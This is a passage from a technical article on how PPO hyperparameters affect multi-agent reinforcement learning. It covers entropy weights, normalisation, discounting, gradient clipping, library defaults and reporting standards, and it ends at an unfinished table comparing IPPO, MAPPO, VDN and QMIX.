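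A large entropy weight makes this permanent. At c_e = 0.3, the formula still has a stable outcome in which both agents play A about 94% of the time. Above roughly 0.32, that outcome no longer exists because each agent acts too randomly for the other to risk A. At 0.5, in the only stable outcome left, both agents play A about 2% of the time.

### Why the same weight differs between games

Many PPO programs normalise advantages. They subtract the mean advantage of the minibatch and divide by its standard deviation s. Subtracting the mean does not change the difference between two actions, but the division turns D into D/s, so the formula becomes:

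```
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−D / (c_e·s)))
```

Measured in units of reward, the entropy weight is now c_e·s. The standard deviation covers everything that makes advantages vary within the minibatch, including chance events, the partners' random actions and the critic's errors. When this noise dominates, s hardly depends on D. The same choice, with D = 0.1 and c_e = 0.01, then looks quite different in games with different amounts of noise:

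| Standard deviation s | D/(c_e·s) | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 62% |

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions the claim that normalisation makes one entropy weight easier to use across environments. This is true for changes of units, because multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies both D and s by ten and leaves the probability the same. But the weight's effect now depends on how large D is relative to the noise, which also varies between games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that advantage normalisation can hide problems with the reward scale.

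The formula gives a rough idea of how changing the entropy weight could affect behaviour in Hanabi. Yu and colleagues searched only 0.01 and 0.015 and chose 0.015 for two players, while Forkel and colleagues went up to 0.05. Suppose that advantages are normalised and that one of two actions is better by 3% of s. The probability of the better action is then 95% at an entropy weight of 0.01, 88% at 0.015 and 65% at 0.05. Yu and colleagues' search therefore covered a small part of the range in which behaviour changes.

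Without noise, s comes only from the two actions and equals D·√(p(1 − p)). D then cancels, so a payoff difference of 0.001 produces the same pull towards the better action as one of 1,000. For any entropy weight below about 1.5, this pull is stronger than the entropy bonus at every probability, and the policy becomes deterministic. A simple matrix game with fixed payoffs can come close to this case if the partner has also become predictable.

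Sparse rewards cause a different problem. Before a team has found any reward, its advantages consist mostly of small errors by the critic. If s is 0.001, an entropy weight of 0.01 is worth only 0.00001 in units of reward, and division by s has magnified the errors a thousandfold. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes how such amplified noise can outweigh the entropy term and stall exploration. Its remedy is to scale returns instead of advantages, shrinking large ones to a range of about 0 to 1 and leaving small ones as they are. With that change, a single entropy weight of 0.0003 served all its domains. (Its agent learns with a model of the environment and is not a PPO agent.)

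The standard deviation s also changes during training. It tends to fall as partners become more predictable, and the entropy weight in units of reward falls with it, even though c_e stays fixed. Normalising advantages therefore creates an entropy schedule that does not appear in any table of settings.

### An entropy bonus is not maximum-entropy learning

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, entropy is part of the return. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give the objective as:

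```
J = E[ Σ_t γ^t · ( r_t + α·H_t ) ]
```

Here α is the entropy weight and H_t is the policy's entropy at step t. PPO's bonus is narrower. It rewards randomness in each situation in the batch, but the advantages count only rewards, so a PPO agent gains nothing by steering towards situations where it can be random later. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel compare the entropy term to a penalty for mental effort. In this comparison, the usual bonus counts the effort an action takes now but ignores the effort it will cause later.

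Zhang and colleagues built a small example in which this matters. An agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state the agent picks again, earning 1 if the number is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state every number earns −1. The right first choice is therefore a negative number.

With α = 1, maximum-entropy learning favours the bad state because its total of reward plus entropy is higher. The agent can choose at random there, which gives an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69 and a total of about −0.31. In the good state it has to stay within a band of width 0.2, which gives an entropy of log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 (the entropy of a continuous choice can be negative) and a total of about −0.61. As this predicts, soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy method, learned to pick positive numbers,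 while PPO learned to pick negative ones.

The two approaches can give similar results. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel added future entropy to the returns of A2C, a relative of PPO without clipping, and trained it on Atari games with an entropy weight of 0.01. This version did as well as the ordinary one, or possibly better, with three seeds and no retuning. In a separate test with Q-learning, they found that counting entropy as reward can encourage longer episodes, because each extra step adds a positive amount to the return.

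A paper that reports "PPO with entropy regularisation" should state whether entropy enters the returns. Some methods make this explicit, such as EAPO, which *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) describes as training a separate critic to predict future entropy.

### Training with entropy and testing without it

After training, an experimenter can sample the agents' actions from their learned probabilities or use greedy evaluation, in which the agents always take the most probable action. *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) explains that the greedy policy is the natural optimum in ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas the optimum under entropy regularisation is stochastic. Greedy evaluation after training with an entropy bonus therefore measures a different policy from the one the agents and their partners adapted to.

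In the prisoner's dilemma above, agents trained with c_e = 1 cooperate 23% of the time when they sample their actions and never under greedy evaluation. Reporting both figures takes almost no extra work and helps show how cooperation is spread across agents. If sampled actions give 40% cooperation, greedy evaluation also gives 40% when two in five agents always cooperate, but 0% when every agent cooperates 40% of the time.

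In shared-reward tasks, greedy evaluation often raises the score. In the toy game, matching on A or on B earns 2 and a mismatch earns −2. Two agents that each play A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise match 82% of the time and average 1.28. Under greedy evaluation they always match and score 2. A comparison in which one algorithm acts greedily and the other samples its actions could therefore show a gap unrelated to what the agents learned. Pairing agents from different runs complicates the comparison further, because randomness in training also affects which conventions agents adopt, as Forkel and colleagues prove under certain conditions.

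### Entropy schedules

A fixed entropy weight involves a compromise between exploration and convergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) compared six weights for a single PPO learner that adjusts a genetic algorithm while it runs. With a plain reward, PPO tended to settle early on poor policies. Higher entropy weights led it to discover more varied policies, but its performance kept fluctuating with longer training instead of converging.

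An entropy schedule starts with a high weight and lowers it, so that agents explore first and settle later. Christianos and colleagues used one for Pareto Actor-Critic, a method related to PPO that trains each agent as if its partners will choose whatever action is best for everyone. The starting weights vary by a factor of 25 between games:

| Game | Rewards | Entropy weight | Share of training over which it falls |
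|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, two agents | From −30 to 11 | 20 to 0.1 | 80% |
| Penalty | From −100 to 10 | 4 to 0.1 | 80% |
| Boulder Push | ±0.1 per push, 1 for finishing | 0.8 to 0.01 | 100% |
| Level-Based Foraging, two agents | 1 for success, −0.6 for a failed attempt | 0.8 to 0.02 | 80% |
| Level-Based Foraging, three agents | The same | 0.8 to 0.02 | 100% |

In Climbing, the three actions are worth 11, 7 and 6 if the partner always gives the best reply. At a starting entropy weight of 20, the formula gives them probabilities of 38%, 32% and 30%, which is close to random choice. Once the weight has fallen to 0.1, the agent practically always picks the first action. These figures assume that the program does not rescale the payoffs. The same starting weight would far outweigh the reward in Level-Based Foraging, where success earns 1.

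The settings published by Christianos and colleagues are incomplete. The text of their paper gives starting entropy weights of 1.5 and 0.8, while its tables list 4 and 20 for the matrix games and cover only the two methods they propose. MAPPO, one of the algorithms they compared, settled on a suboptimal joint action in both Climbing games, but it is unclear which entropy schedule it had. The schedule matters for the conclusion because, in the stag hunt calculation, a high entropy weight alone can drive ordinary learners away from a risky but better outcome.

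An entropy-weight schedule defined as a share of training also depends on the planned length of the run, as learning-rate annealing does. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Adaptive Exploration* (2024) instead multiplies the entropy weight by the recent average return as a fraction of the maximum. The weight then rises as the agent improves, whereas the usual schedule lowers it during training. In a public goods game, where the average payoff grows with the fraction of cooperators, this rule would make cooperating populations act more randomly than defecting ones.

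### The value-loss weight

How much c_v matters depends on whether an agent's policy and critic share layers, which is separate from whether agents share parameters with each other. Sharing layers can save effort because features learned for the policy may help the critic, and vice versa. But the gradients of the two objectives may differ in size and direction, as *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

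Suppose the policy term would change one weight in a shared layer by +0.2 and the value term would change it by −0.3. With a value-loss weight c_v of 0.5, the total change is 0.2 − 0.15 = +0.05. With c_v = 1, it is −0.1, so the weight moves the other way. The value-loss weight therefore determines which objective has more influence on the features that the policy and value function share.

The right value of c_v also depends on the reward scale. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the squared value errors by a hundred but leaves normalised advantages unchanged. Value normalisation largely removes this dependence. The definition of the value loss also varies. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel multiply the squared error by ½, but the original PPO paper does not, so a weight of 0.5 with the ½ is equivalent to 0.25 without it.

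Schulman, Chen and Abbeel found that a value-loss weight of 0.5 worked robustly across several environments for A2C with layers shared between the policy and value function. Their theory of soft Q-learning implied a weight of 1/c_e, where c_e is the entropy weight, but learning was unstable at the resulting value of 100 for c_e = 0.01. The experiments used Atari games with a single learner, so they are stronger evidence for avoiding extreme values than for using 0.5 with teams.

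When the policy and critic are separate networks, the value loss has no direct effect on the policy. Schulman and colleagues call its coefficient irrelevant in this case. It could still change how fast the critic learns, but Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into steps, nearly cancels it:

```
step = learning rate × m / (√v + κ)
```

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and κ is a small constant. Doubling c_v doubles both m and √v, so the step stays almost the same unless gradients are tiny. Yu and colleagues set κ to 0.00001. At that setting, halving c_v shrinks the critic's step by about 1% for a steady gradient of 0.001, and by a third for a steady gradient of 0.00001.

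Yu and colleagues train the policy and critic as separate networks with separate Adam updates, and their loss has no value-loss weight. The choice between shared layers and separate networks can complicate comparisons between IPPO and MAPPO. In IPPO, the policy and critic receive the same observations and can easily share layers, whereas MAPPO's critic usually receives different inputs. If an experimenter uses shared layers for IPPO and separate networks for MAPPO, a search over the value-loss weight c_v tunes only IPPO, and a difference in results could come from the network design instead of the critic's information.

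### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping limits the length of the gradient, called its norm. If the norm exceeds the limit, the program shrinks every component by the same factor:

```
g ← g × min( 1, limit / ‖g‖ )
```

A program can clip the policy and critic together even when they are separate networks, and then a large value error slows the policy. Suppose the policy gradient has norm 0.3, the weighted value gradient has norm 2, and the joint limit is 0.5. Then:

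```
joint norm  = √(0.3² + 2²) ≈ 2.02
factor      = 0.5 / 2.02   ≈ 0.25
policy part = 0.3 × 0.25   ≈ 0.07
```

The policy gradient was below the limit by itself, so separate clipping would have left it at 0.3. Joint clipping also lets c_v affect the policy when the networks are separate, which it otherwise would not. In this example, halving c_v reduces the value gradient to 1 and raises the clipped policy gradient to 0.14. With a joint limit of 10, which Yu and colleagues and Christianos and colleagues use, clipping would have no effect here.

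Adam cancels the shrinkage from clipping if it is steady. If clipping multiplies the policy gradient by 0.25 at every step, m and √v both shrink by that factor, so the step stays the same size apart from the effect of κ. With plain gradient descent, the policy would learn four times more slowly.

Adam does not undo gradient shrinkage that varies from batch to batch. If the critic's error jumps for a few batches, perhaps because the partners have suddenly changed their behaviour, those batches count only a quarter as much as usual in Adam's running average of the policy gradient, so the policy learns less from the unfamiliar experience.

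The reverse happens when a long period of clipping ends. The policy gradient returns from 0.07 to 0.3, but √v is still based mostly on the smaller values. With Adam's usual averaging constants (0.9 for m and 0.999 for v) and a gradient that keeps its direction, the policy's updates grow to a little over three times their normal size within about 25 steps, then slowly shrink back.

If the policy and critic share layers, clipping scales the policy and critic parts of the gradient by the same factor, so the balance between them does not change.

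### What γ and λ do to the learning signal

In the return, a reward k steps away has weight γ^k. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives a rough horizon of 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 25 steps for γ = 0.96. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 37% with γ = 0.99 and under 2% with γ = 0.96.

In the advantage estimate, the weights of later surprises fall by a factor of γλ per step, which is a faster decay:

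| γ | Horizon of the return, 1/(1 − γ) | γλ with λ = 0.95 | Horizon of the advantage, 1/(1 − γλ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.9405 | 17 steps |
| 0.96 | 25 steps | 0.912 | 11 steps |

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a prediction error 100 steps later adds only 0.2% of its size to the current action's advantage estimate. The critic has to account for the rest by predicting the later reward. If the critic were perfect, λ would change only the noise in the advantage estimates and not their average, but γ would still change the objective.

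Implementation details can weaken λ's effect. In StarCraft, a unit may die long before the battle ends. An implementation can drop the unit's later time steps and add all later rewards to the moment of death. Yu and colleagues explain that even a one-step estimate at that moment then covers the rest of the battle, so λ can no longer limit the noise. They got better results when they kept the later steps and gave the critic an input that was blank except for the agent's identity.

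McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, show that the discount factor γ can strongly affect performance even when an agent has no partners. They trained a single PPO agent to defend a simulated computer network, with 20 runs per setting. Changing only the discount factor, the learning rate or the clipping threshold drastically changed performance after 2.5 million steps. Some of that difference may reflect how fast the agents learned, because the runs with a changed discount factor or learning rate were still improving when training ended.

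### How γ changes the incentive to cooperate

In a shared-reward task, the discount factor γ affects how the team weighs early rewards against late ones, but all agents still have the same objective. In a social dilemma, γ can also determine whether cooperating is in an agent's interest.

Consider the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, repeated without end. Each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round. An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation holds if:

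```
3 / (1 − γ)  ≥  5 + γ / (1 − γ)
3            ≥  5·(1 − γ) + γ
γ            ≥  0.5
```

At γ = 0.4, cooperating has a discounted return of 5 and defecting has 5.67. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 300 and 104. When retaliation is milder, γ must be higher for cooperation to remain worthwhile. If the partner punishes for two rounds and then forgives, γ must be at least 0.62, and a single round of punishment is not enough at any γ below 1.

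These thresholds apply to rounds, while PPO discounts per time step. If a round takes k steps, the discount per round is γ^k. For rounds of 17 to 68 steps, permanent retaliation sustains cooperation with γ = 0.99 but not with γ = 0.96. Two experiments on the same dilemma could therefore give agents opposite incentives, even if both use ordinary discount factors. The definition of a step also varies. In the Hanabi experiments of Yu and colleagues, one step for an agent covers one turn by every player, and the agent's reward for that step is the sum of the rewards from those turns.

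Reaching the threshold does not guarantee that PPO agents will cooperate. Permanent defection is also stable at every γ, and an agent can retaliate only if it observes or remembers what its partner did. Retaliation also has to happen within an episode, because PPO treats a partner that becomes less cooperative over training as a change in the environment, not as a consequence of the agent's own defection.

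### Early evidence from Q-learning

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo et al., 2017) varied the discount factor and other settings in two grid games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can temporarily remove each other from the game with a beam. Frequent use of the beam counts as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are near when one catches it. Hunting alone counts as defection.

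The agents used deep Q-networks, which learn the value of each action instead of a policy. Their default discount factor was 0.99. Each agent learned from a constantly refreshed store of 100,000 or 1 million past experiences, called a "batch" in the paper.

| Change | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| Larger store of experience | Less defection | Less defection |
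| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |

The discount factor has the opposite effect here to the one it has in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where patience makes cooperation possible. In Gathering, this is probably due to the timing of the rewards. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma brings an immediate reward and later punishment. Using the beam in Gathering brings no reward at first, but the agent benefits later, when the rival is gone and the apples are free to collect, so patience favours defection. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to defect, because they could not collect apples fast enough to gain from removing a rival. Leibo and colleagues offer no similar explanation for Wolfpack.

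They attribute the effect of network size to the difficulty of each strategy. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, so a larger network helps agents defect. In Wolfpack, coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone, so a larger network helps agents cooperate. They also suggest that storing more experience gives agents more data about the other player, which makes it easier to dodge the beam in Gathering and to coordinate in Wolfpack.

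These results show that settings can change how much agents defect and that the direction may depend on the game, but we cannot predict from them what PPO would do. PPO discards each batch after use, so its batch size has a different role from the size of a store that mixes old and new experience. The Q-learning agents also explored by choosing random actions, at a rate that fell from 100% to 10%, instead of using an entropy bonus. *SocialJax* (2025) provides games of this kind with IPPO and MAPPO as standard algorithms, so experimenters can test whether the effect of the discount factor also occurs with PPO.

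## How much do settings differ between code libraries and papers?

An experimenter who uses a library's defaults has still chosen a value for every setting in PPO's loss, and those values differ widely between libraries. The table compares the defaults of RLlib, the Ray project's reinforcement-learning library, with those of the library behind CleanMARL's *Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* and with the settings Yu and colleagues published for MAPPO.

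| Setting | RLlib | CleanMARL | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping threshold, ε | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 on most SMAC maps |
| Batch | 4,000 time steps | 3 episodes | 3,200 time steps in SMAC |
| Epochs | 30 | 3 | 5 to 15 in SMAC |
| Minibatches | 128 samples each | No such setting | 1 on most SMAC maps |
| Learning rate | 0.00005, constant | 0.0008 | 0.0005 in SMAC, no schedule listed |
| Discount factor, γ | From RLlib's general settings | 0.99 | 0.99 |
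| Advantage parameter, λ | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Entropy weight, c_e | 0 | 0.001 | 0.015 in two-player Hanabi |
| Value-loss weight, c_v | 1.0 | No such setting | No such setting |
| Gradient limit | None | None | 10 |
| Value clipping | Threshold of 10 | No such setting | Same ε as the policy |

The RLlib column applies to the version that uses the name `num_epochs` for the number of epochs. In 2024, Ray used the names `num_sgd_iter` and `sgd_minibatch_size` for the same values, so settings in a file written for one version may need renaming for the other.

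The largest difference is in the number of gradient steps per batch. RLlib splits 4,000 samples into about 31 minibatches and passes over them 30 times, for roughly 940 steps. CleanMARL has no minibatch setting, so its three epochs presumably mean three steps. An Adam step usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so one batch can move a weight by up to about 0.047 in RLlib and 0.0024 in CleanMARL. But CleanMARL's batches are also much smaller, so if an episode lasts 50 time steps, the possible movement per time step of experience is similar in the two libraries. RLlib's later gradient steps still use far more outdated data, and clipping can take effect at many more steps.

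RLlib's defaults for λ and the entropy weight also matter for cooperation. The default λ is 1, which with γ = 0.99 gives the advantage estimate a horizon of 100 steps, compared with 17 steps at λ = 0.95. The default entropy weight is zero, as in skrl's *Independent Proximal Policy Optimization (IPPO)*. In Hanabi, agents from different runs coordinated well with an entropy weight of 0.05 and poorly with 0.01, so the default of zero is at the unfavourable end of the range for testing coordination.

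Unlike the standard clipped version of PPO, RLlib also adds a penalty to the loss for KL divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty's weight starts at 0.2, and the target divergence is 0.01. This penalty discourages large policy changes, so RLlib's updates are more constrained than they would be with its ε of 0.3 alone.

Some libraries have more than one set of defaults, so a paper that says only that it used the defaults doesn't fully specify its settings. MARLlib builds on RLlib's PPO but changes how it carries out the gradient steps, and it keeps common settings in one file and settings tuned for each environment in another. *BenchMARL* (2023) presents a library that loads each part of an experiment from its own configuration file and lets users override the experiment and algorithm settings separately.

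### The spread in published studies

*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) trained up to 64 agents to share a simulated fishery, where each agent gains by fishing more but the stock can collapse. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that judge each other's past behaviour. In one of its games, a donor can give up 0.3 in reward to give a partner 0.5. The table also includes the TABX battles of Lee and colleagues and two experiments in Overcooked, one training agents in many generated kitchens and the other training an agent with a varied population of partners. A dash marks a value missing from the published list of settings.

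| Setting | Danassis and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Overcooked, many kitchens | Overcooked, varied partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Epochs | – | – | 4 | 4 | – |
| Minibatches | – | 4 | "Batch size 32" | 2 | 10 of 2,000 samples |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.004 | 0.0003, annealed | 0.0008 |
| λ | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | – |
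| c_e | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 or 0.04, for a different entropy |
| c_v | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient limit | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.1 |

All five use γ = 0.99, but most of their other settings differ. The learning rates span a factor of 40 and the clipping thresholds a factor of six. Some of this variation is reasonable, because the tasks differ in reward scale and number of agents. But the value-loss weights differ by a factor of ten even between the two Overcooked experiments, which use the same game.

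The entropy weight in the last column multiplies a different quantity, the entropy of the population's average policy, which the experimenters added to the reward. This entropy is high when half the agents always turn left and half always turn right, even though each agent is perfectly predictable.

Danassis and colleagues chose RLlib to limit variation from implementation details, and they write that they left all settings at their defaults. Yet their table gives a learning rate of 0.0001, twice the RLlib default above. They may have used a version with another default, or changed the value without saying so. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to guess. (Some papers on the public goods game contain similar conflicts.)

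Their main finding is that the agents' total payoff rose by 258% on average, with eight runs per condition, when all of them could see an arbitrary repeating signal, which let them take turns. The agents with and without the signal had the same settings, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But both used only one configuration, which had no entropy bonus, and the size of the gain could change if another configuration helped the agents without a signal avoid collapse.

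### One name for different computations

Two programs can train differently with the same settings if they interpret the numbers differently. The minibatch setting is easy to get wrong because it can be either the number of minibatches or the size of each one. In RLlib, a value of 128 means 128 samples per minibatch. Treating it as a count would give 128 minibatches of about 31 samples each, and four times as many gradient steps. RLlib's own error message incorrectly describes `minibatch_size` as the number of chunks the batch will be split into.

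Lee and colleagues list a "batch size" of 32 and train in 128 parallel copies of the game. If each minibatch holds the experience of 32 copies, there are four minibatches and 16 gradient steps per batch. If 32 is the number of minibatches, there are 128 gradient steps per batch.

Batch size can be ambiguous when there are several agents. RLlib can count either environment steps or the steps of individual agents. When ten agents share a network, a batch of 4,000 environment steps contains 40,000 samples. With minibatches of 128 samples, each pass over that batch takes ten times as many gradient steps as a pass over a batch of 4,000 agent steps.

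Advantage normalisation depends on which samples the program pools. Suppose one agent's advantages are +1 and −1 and another's are +10 and −10. Normalising each agent separately turns both sets into +1 and −1. Normalising them together divides everything by about 7.1, so the first agent's advantages shrink to ±0.14. Relative to those advantages, the same entropy weight is then about seven times as strong as with separate normalisation. This matters most in social dilemmas where agents have different payoffs. In a shared-reward task with one global critic, all agents have nearly the same advantages, so the choice makes little difference.

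Programs also differ in whether they normalise advantages over each minibatch or over the whole batch. The original PPO code normalises each minibatch, an older code path in RLlib normalises the whole batch, and BenchMARL makes this an option. CleanMARL doesn't normalise advantages by default. Its entropy weight of 0.001 is therefore in units of reward, so nobody can say whether it is weaker or stronger than a weight of 0.01 in a program that normalises.

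"Value clipping" has at least three versions. Yu and colleagues use the same ε for the policy and the critic, while *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the critic a separate threshold. RLlib sets the threshold to 10, the effect of which depends on the reward scale, and an older code path logs a warning if the average reward exceeds the threshold. In the public goods game at r = 4, this warning would appear for cooperators, who earn 15 units per round, but not for defectors, who earn 0.

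Time limits change the practical effect of γ. When a game stops because time has run out, a program can set the value of future rewards to zero or use the critic's estimate of that value. For cooperators in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that estimate is close to 300 at γ = 0.99. If the program uses zero and the agents can observe which round it is, defecting in the last round brings no later penalty. CleanMARL sets the return after the final step to zero.

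MAPPO implementations give the critic different inputs. CleanMARL's critic takes the global state, while MARLlib's takes an agent's own observation plus information from the other agents, including their actions.

### Two programs with the same printed settings

Suppose two papers each train five agents and print ε = 0.2, c_v = 0.5 and c_e = 0.01. Both programs average the clipped policy term P over the agents, but they compute the rest of the loss differently:

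```
Program A:  L = P + 0.5 · mean[ (V − R)² ]     − 0.01 · (mean of the 5 entropies)
Program B:  L = P + 0.5 · mean[ ½ · (V − R)² ] − 0.01 · (sum of the 5 entropies)
```

If the mean squared value error is 4 and each agent's entropy is 1.2, the losses are:

```
Program A:  L = P + 2.0 − 0.012
Program B:  L = P + 1.0 − 0.060
```

Program B's settings are equivalent to c_v = 0.25 and c_e = 0.05 in program A, but a table of settings would not show this. The entropy weights differ by a factor of five, the same factor that changed the Hanabi result. In the earlier estimate for that game, this was enough to lower the probability of the better action from 95% to 65%. If the policy and critic share layers, the critic also has half as much influence on those layers in program B.

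The factor of five would cancel if program B also summed the policy term over agents. The loss printed by Song and colleagues avoids this problem because it sums both the policy and entropy terms over time steps. However, it adds the entropy with a positive weight to a loss that is minimised, which would penalise randomness. They write that the term encourages exploration, so their code probably uses the opposite sign. A new implementation that followed the printed formula would have an effective entropy weight of −0.05.

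### What single-agent research found, and what holds for teams

Researchers first raised concerns about implementation details in work on single agents. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) compared PPO with trust region policy optimization and found that most of PPO's advantage in reward came from additions that appear only in the code or as minor details in the papers. Clipping, the feature that distinguishes PPO in theory, was not the main reason for its success.

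*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists the details that a program has to match to reproduce the official code. Some are hard to discover. For instance, the official code sets Adam's epsilon, a small constant, to 0.00001, but the PPO paper doesn't mention it and the code has no option to change it. PPO's reported score on the Atari game Breakout also varied, from about 275 in the original paper to 114 with a 2018 revision of the official code and 409 with the January 2020 revision.

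Later work showed that the problem persists in popular libraries. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five PPO implementations on 56 games. Three implementations beat human scores in half of their trials, and the other two did so in under 15%. When the team repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of DDPG, another learning algorithm, two of the three outcomes they tested reversed. They also identified 23 papers that treat implementations as interchangeable, including one that compares single-agent and multi-agent results from different implementations of the same algorithm.

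There is less evidence for teams, and some of it contradicts the single-agent advice. An ICLR Blog Track post lists updating on the whole batch at once as a common mistake in PPO programs, but Yu and colleagues found that this worked best for MAPPO on 22 of 23 SMAC maps. A library that copies single-agent PPO can therefore start with a poor setting for teams. The Yokai comparison by Wolski and colleagues agrees with Hundal and colleagues on competence, since half of its 22 IPPO variants failed to learn the game well enough. Neither result shows how often changing libraries would reverse a conclusion about cooperation. To find out, researchers would have to run one cooperation experiment in several libraries, first with each library's defaults and then with matched settings.

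### What a paper has to print

*ReCoDe* (2025), which trains agents with MAPPO to coordinate under learned constraints, gives its MAPPO settings as the defaults of BenchMARL and reports that performance is not particularly sensitive to them. That may well be true, but readers need the library's version to turn the phrase into numbers. To make a multi-agent PPO experiment recoverable, a paper has to give:

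- the loss as the program computes it, including signs, any factor of ½, and whether each term is a sum or a mean over agents and time steps;
- the batch size in samples, the number of epochs, and both the number and the size of the minibatches;
- the learning rate at the start and end, the shape of the schedule, the planned length of the run, and Adam's constants;
- γ and λ, and what happens at a time limit;
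- what the program normalises, and over which samples;
- the formula and threshold for value clipping, and whether gradient clipping treats the policy and critic together;
- which networks the agents share and what the critic sees;
- the exact version of the code, with every change from its defaults.

Most of this takes no extra writing. A program that reads its settings from files can save the complete set it used, including defaults, to a file that researchers can publish with the code. Readers also need the code, because the settings file would look the same for programs A and B.

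A quick way to check whether a paper reports its settings fully is to calculate the number of gradient steps per batch and the learning rate halfway through training from the paper alone. The Overcooked experiment with many kitchens takes 8 steps per batch and, if the annealing is linear to zero, has a halfway rate of 0.00015. Song and colleagues don't report enough to calculate either value. They list four minibatches but no number of epochs, and they write that they follow CleanRL, a single-agent library. Their learning rate of 0.00025 is also the rate from which the official PPO code anneals to zero on Atari games, so their halfway rate could be 0.00025 or half that.

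## Has better tuning reversed the ranking of cooperative algorithms?

The main alternatives to PPO on shared-reward tasks are value-decomposition methods, of which QMIX is the best known. Studies published between 2020 and 2022 on the StarCraft benchmark SMAC and its successor disagreed about whether PPO performed better than QMIX, worse, or about the same. Tuning explains part of the disagreement, but the studies also used different networks, critic inputs and game versions.

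### How QMIX works

Like the deep Q-networks in Gathering and Wolfpack, QMIX agents learn action values. Each agent i has a network Q_i that scores its available actions from its own observations. Training combines these scores into a team value, Q_tot, and fits that to the team's reward:

```
VDN:   Q_tot = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_N
QMIX:  Q_tot = f(Q_1, …, Q_N; global state),   with ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0
Loss:  [ r + γ·max Q_tot(next step) − Q_tot ]²
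```

VDN (value decomposition networks), the older and simpler method, adds up the agents' individual scores to estimate the team value. QMIX replaces the sum with a small mixing network, constrained so that raising one agent's score never lowers the team value. The best joint action then consists of each agent's own best action, so the agents can act separately after training.

The monotonicity constraint can keep QMIX from choosing the best joint action. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two agents earn 12 if both choose the first of three actions, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Whether the first action is good depends on what the partner chooses, and QMIX's mixing network cannot express this dependence. QMIX may therefore value the best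 joint action at −12 and choose one that earns 0.

QMIX also keeps a replay buffer, often of 5,000 episodes, and explores by taking random actions, whose share typically falls from 100% to 5% during training. The length of this decline is a setting discussed below.

### PPO's reputation and the IPPO result of 2020

Yu and colleagues suggest two reasons why researchers seldom used PPO for teams. One is the belief that PPO needs more experience than methods that reuse their data, because it discards each batch. The other is that tuning habits from single-agent work often give poor results with several agents. QMIX had weaknesses too. Hu and colleagues recount that QMIX and VDN won no games on three of the hardest maps in the original SMAC experiments.

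Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then tested IPPO on 16 maps, tuning it lightly for each one. IPPO clearly beat QMIX on corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. It also beat an early version of MAPPO reported in another manuscript. After 10 million steps, IPPO's median win rate was 80% against MAPPO's 0% on corridor, 60% against 9% on 6h_vs_8z, and 90% against 80% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

The comparison with QMIX does not isolate the effect of PPO's settings, because the networks also differed. On most maps, IPPO processed the last four observations with a convolutional network, whereas QMIX normally uses a recurrent network, which carries memory between steps. The comparison with MAPPO is better controlled, because Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested their own code with a critic that saw the full state. This version did substantially worse on several hard maps, but they had chosen its other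 settings for a local critic, and the state that SMAC provides omits details about each agent.

IPPO beat QMIX on the three hard maps, but Yu and colleagues later described its published scores as worse than QMIX's overall.

### The EPyMARL benchmark

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2021), Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues used their code library EPyMARL to compare nine algorithms on 25 tasks. They tuned each algorithm on one task per environment, with three seeds for each combination of settings, then used the best combination on that environment's other tasks. The final runs used five seeds. The table shows the highest average return reached during training on selected tasks.

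| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
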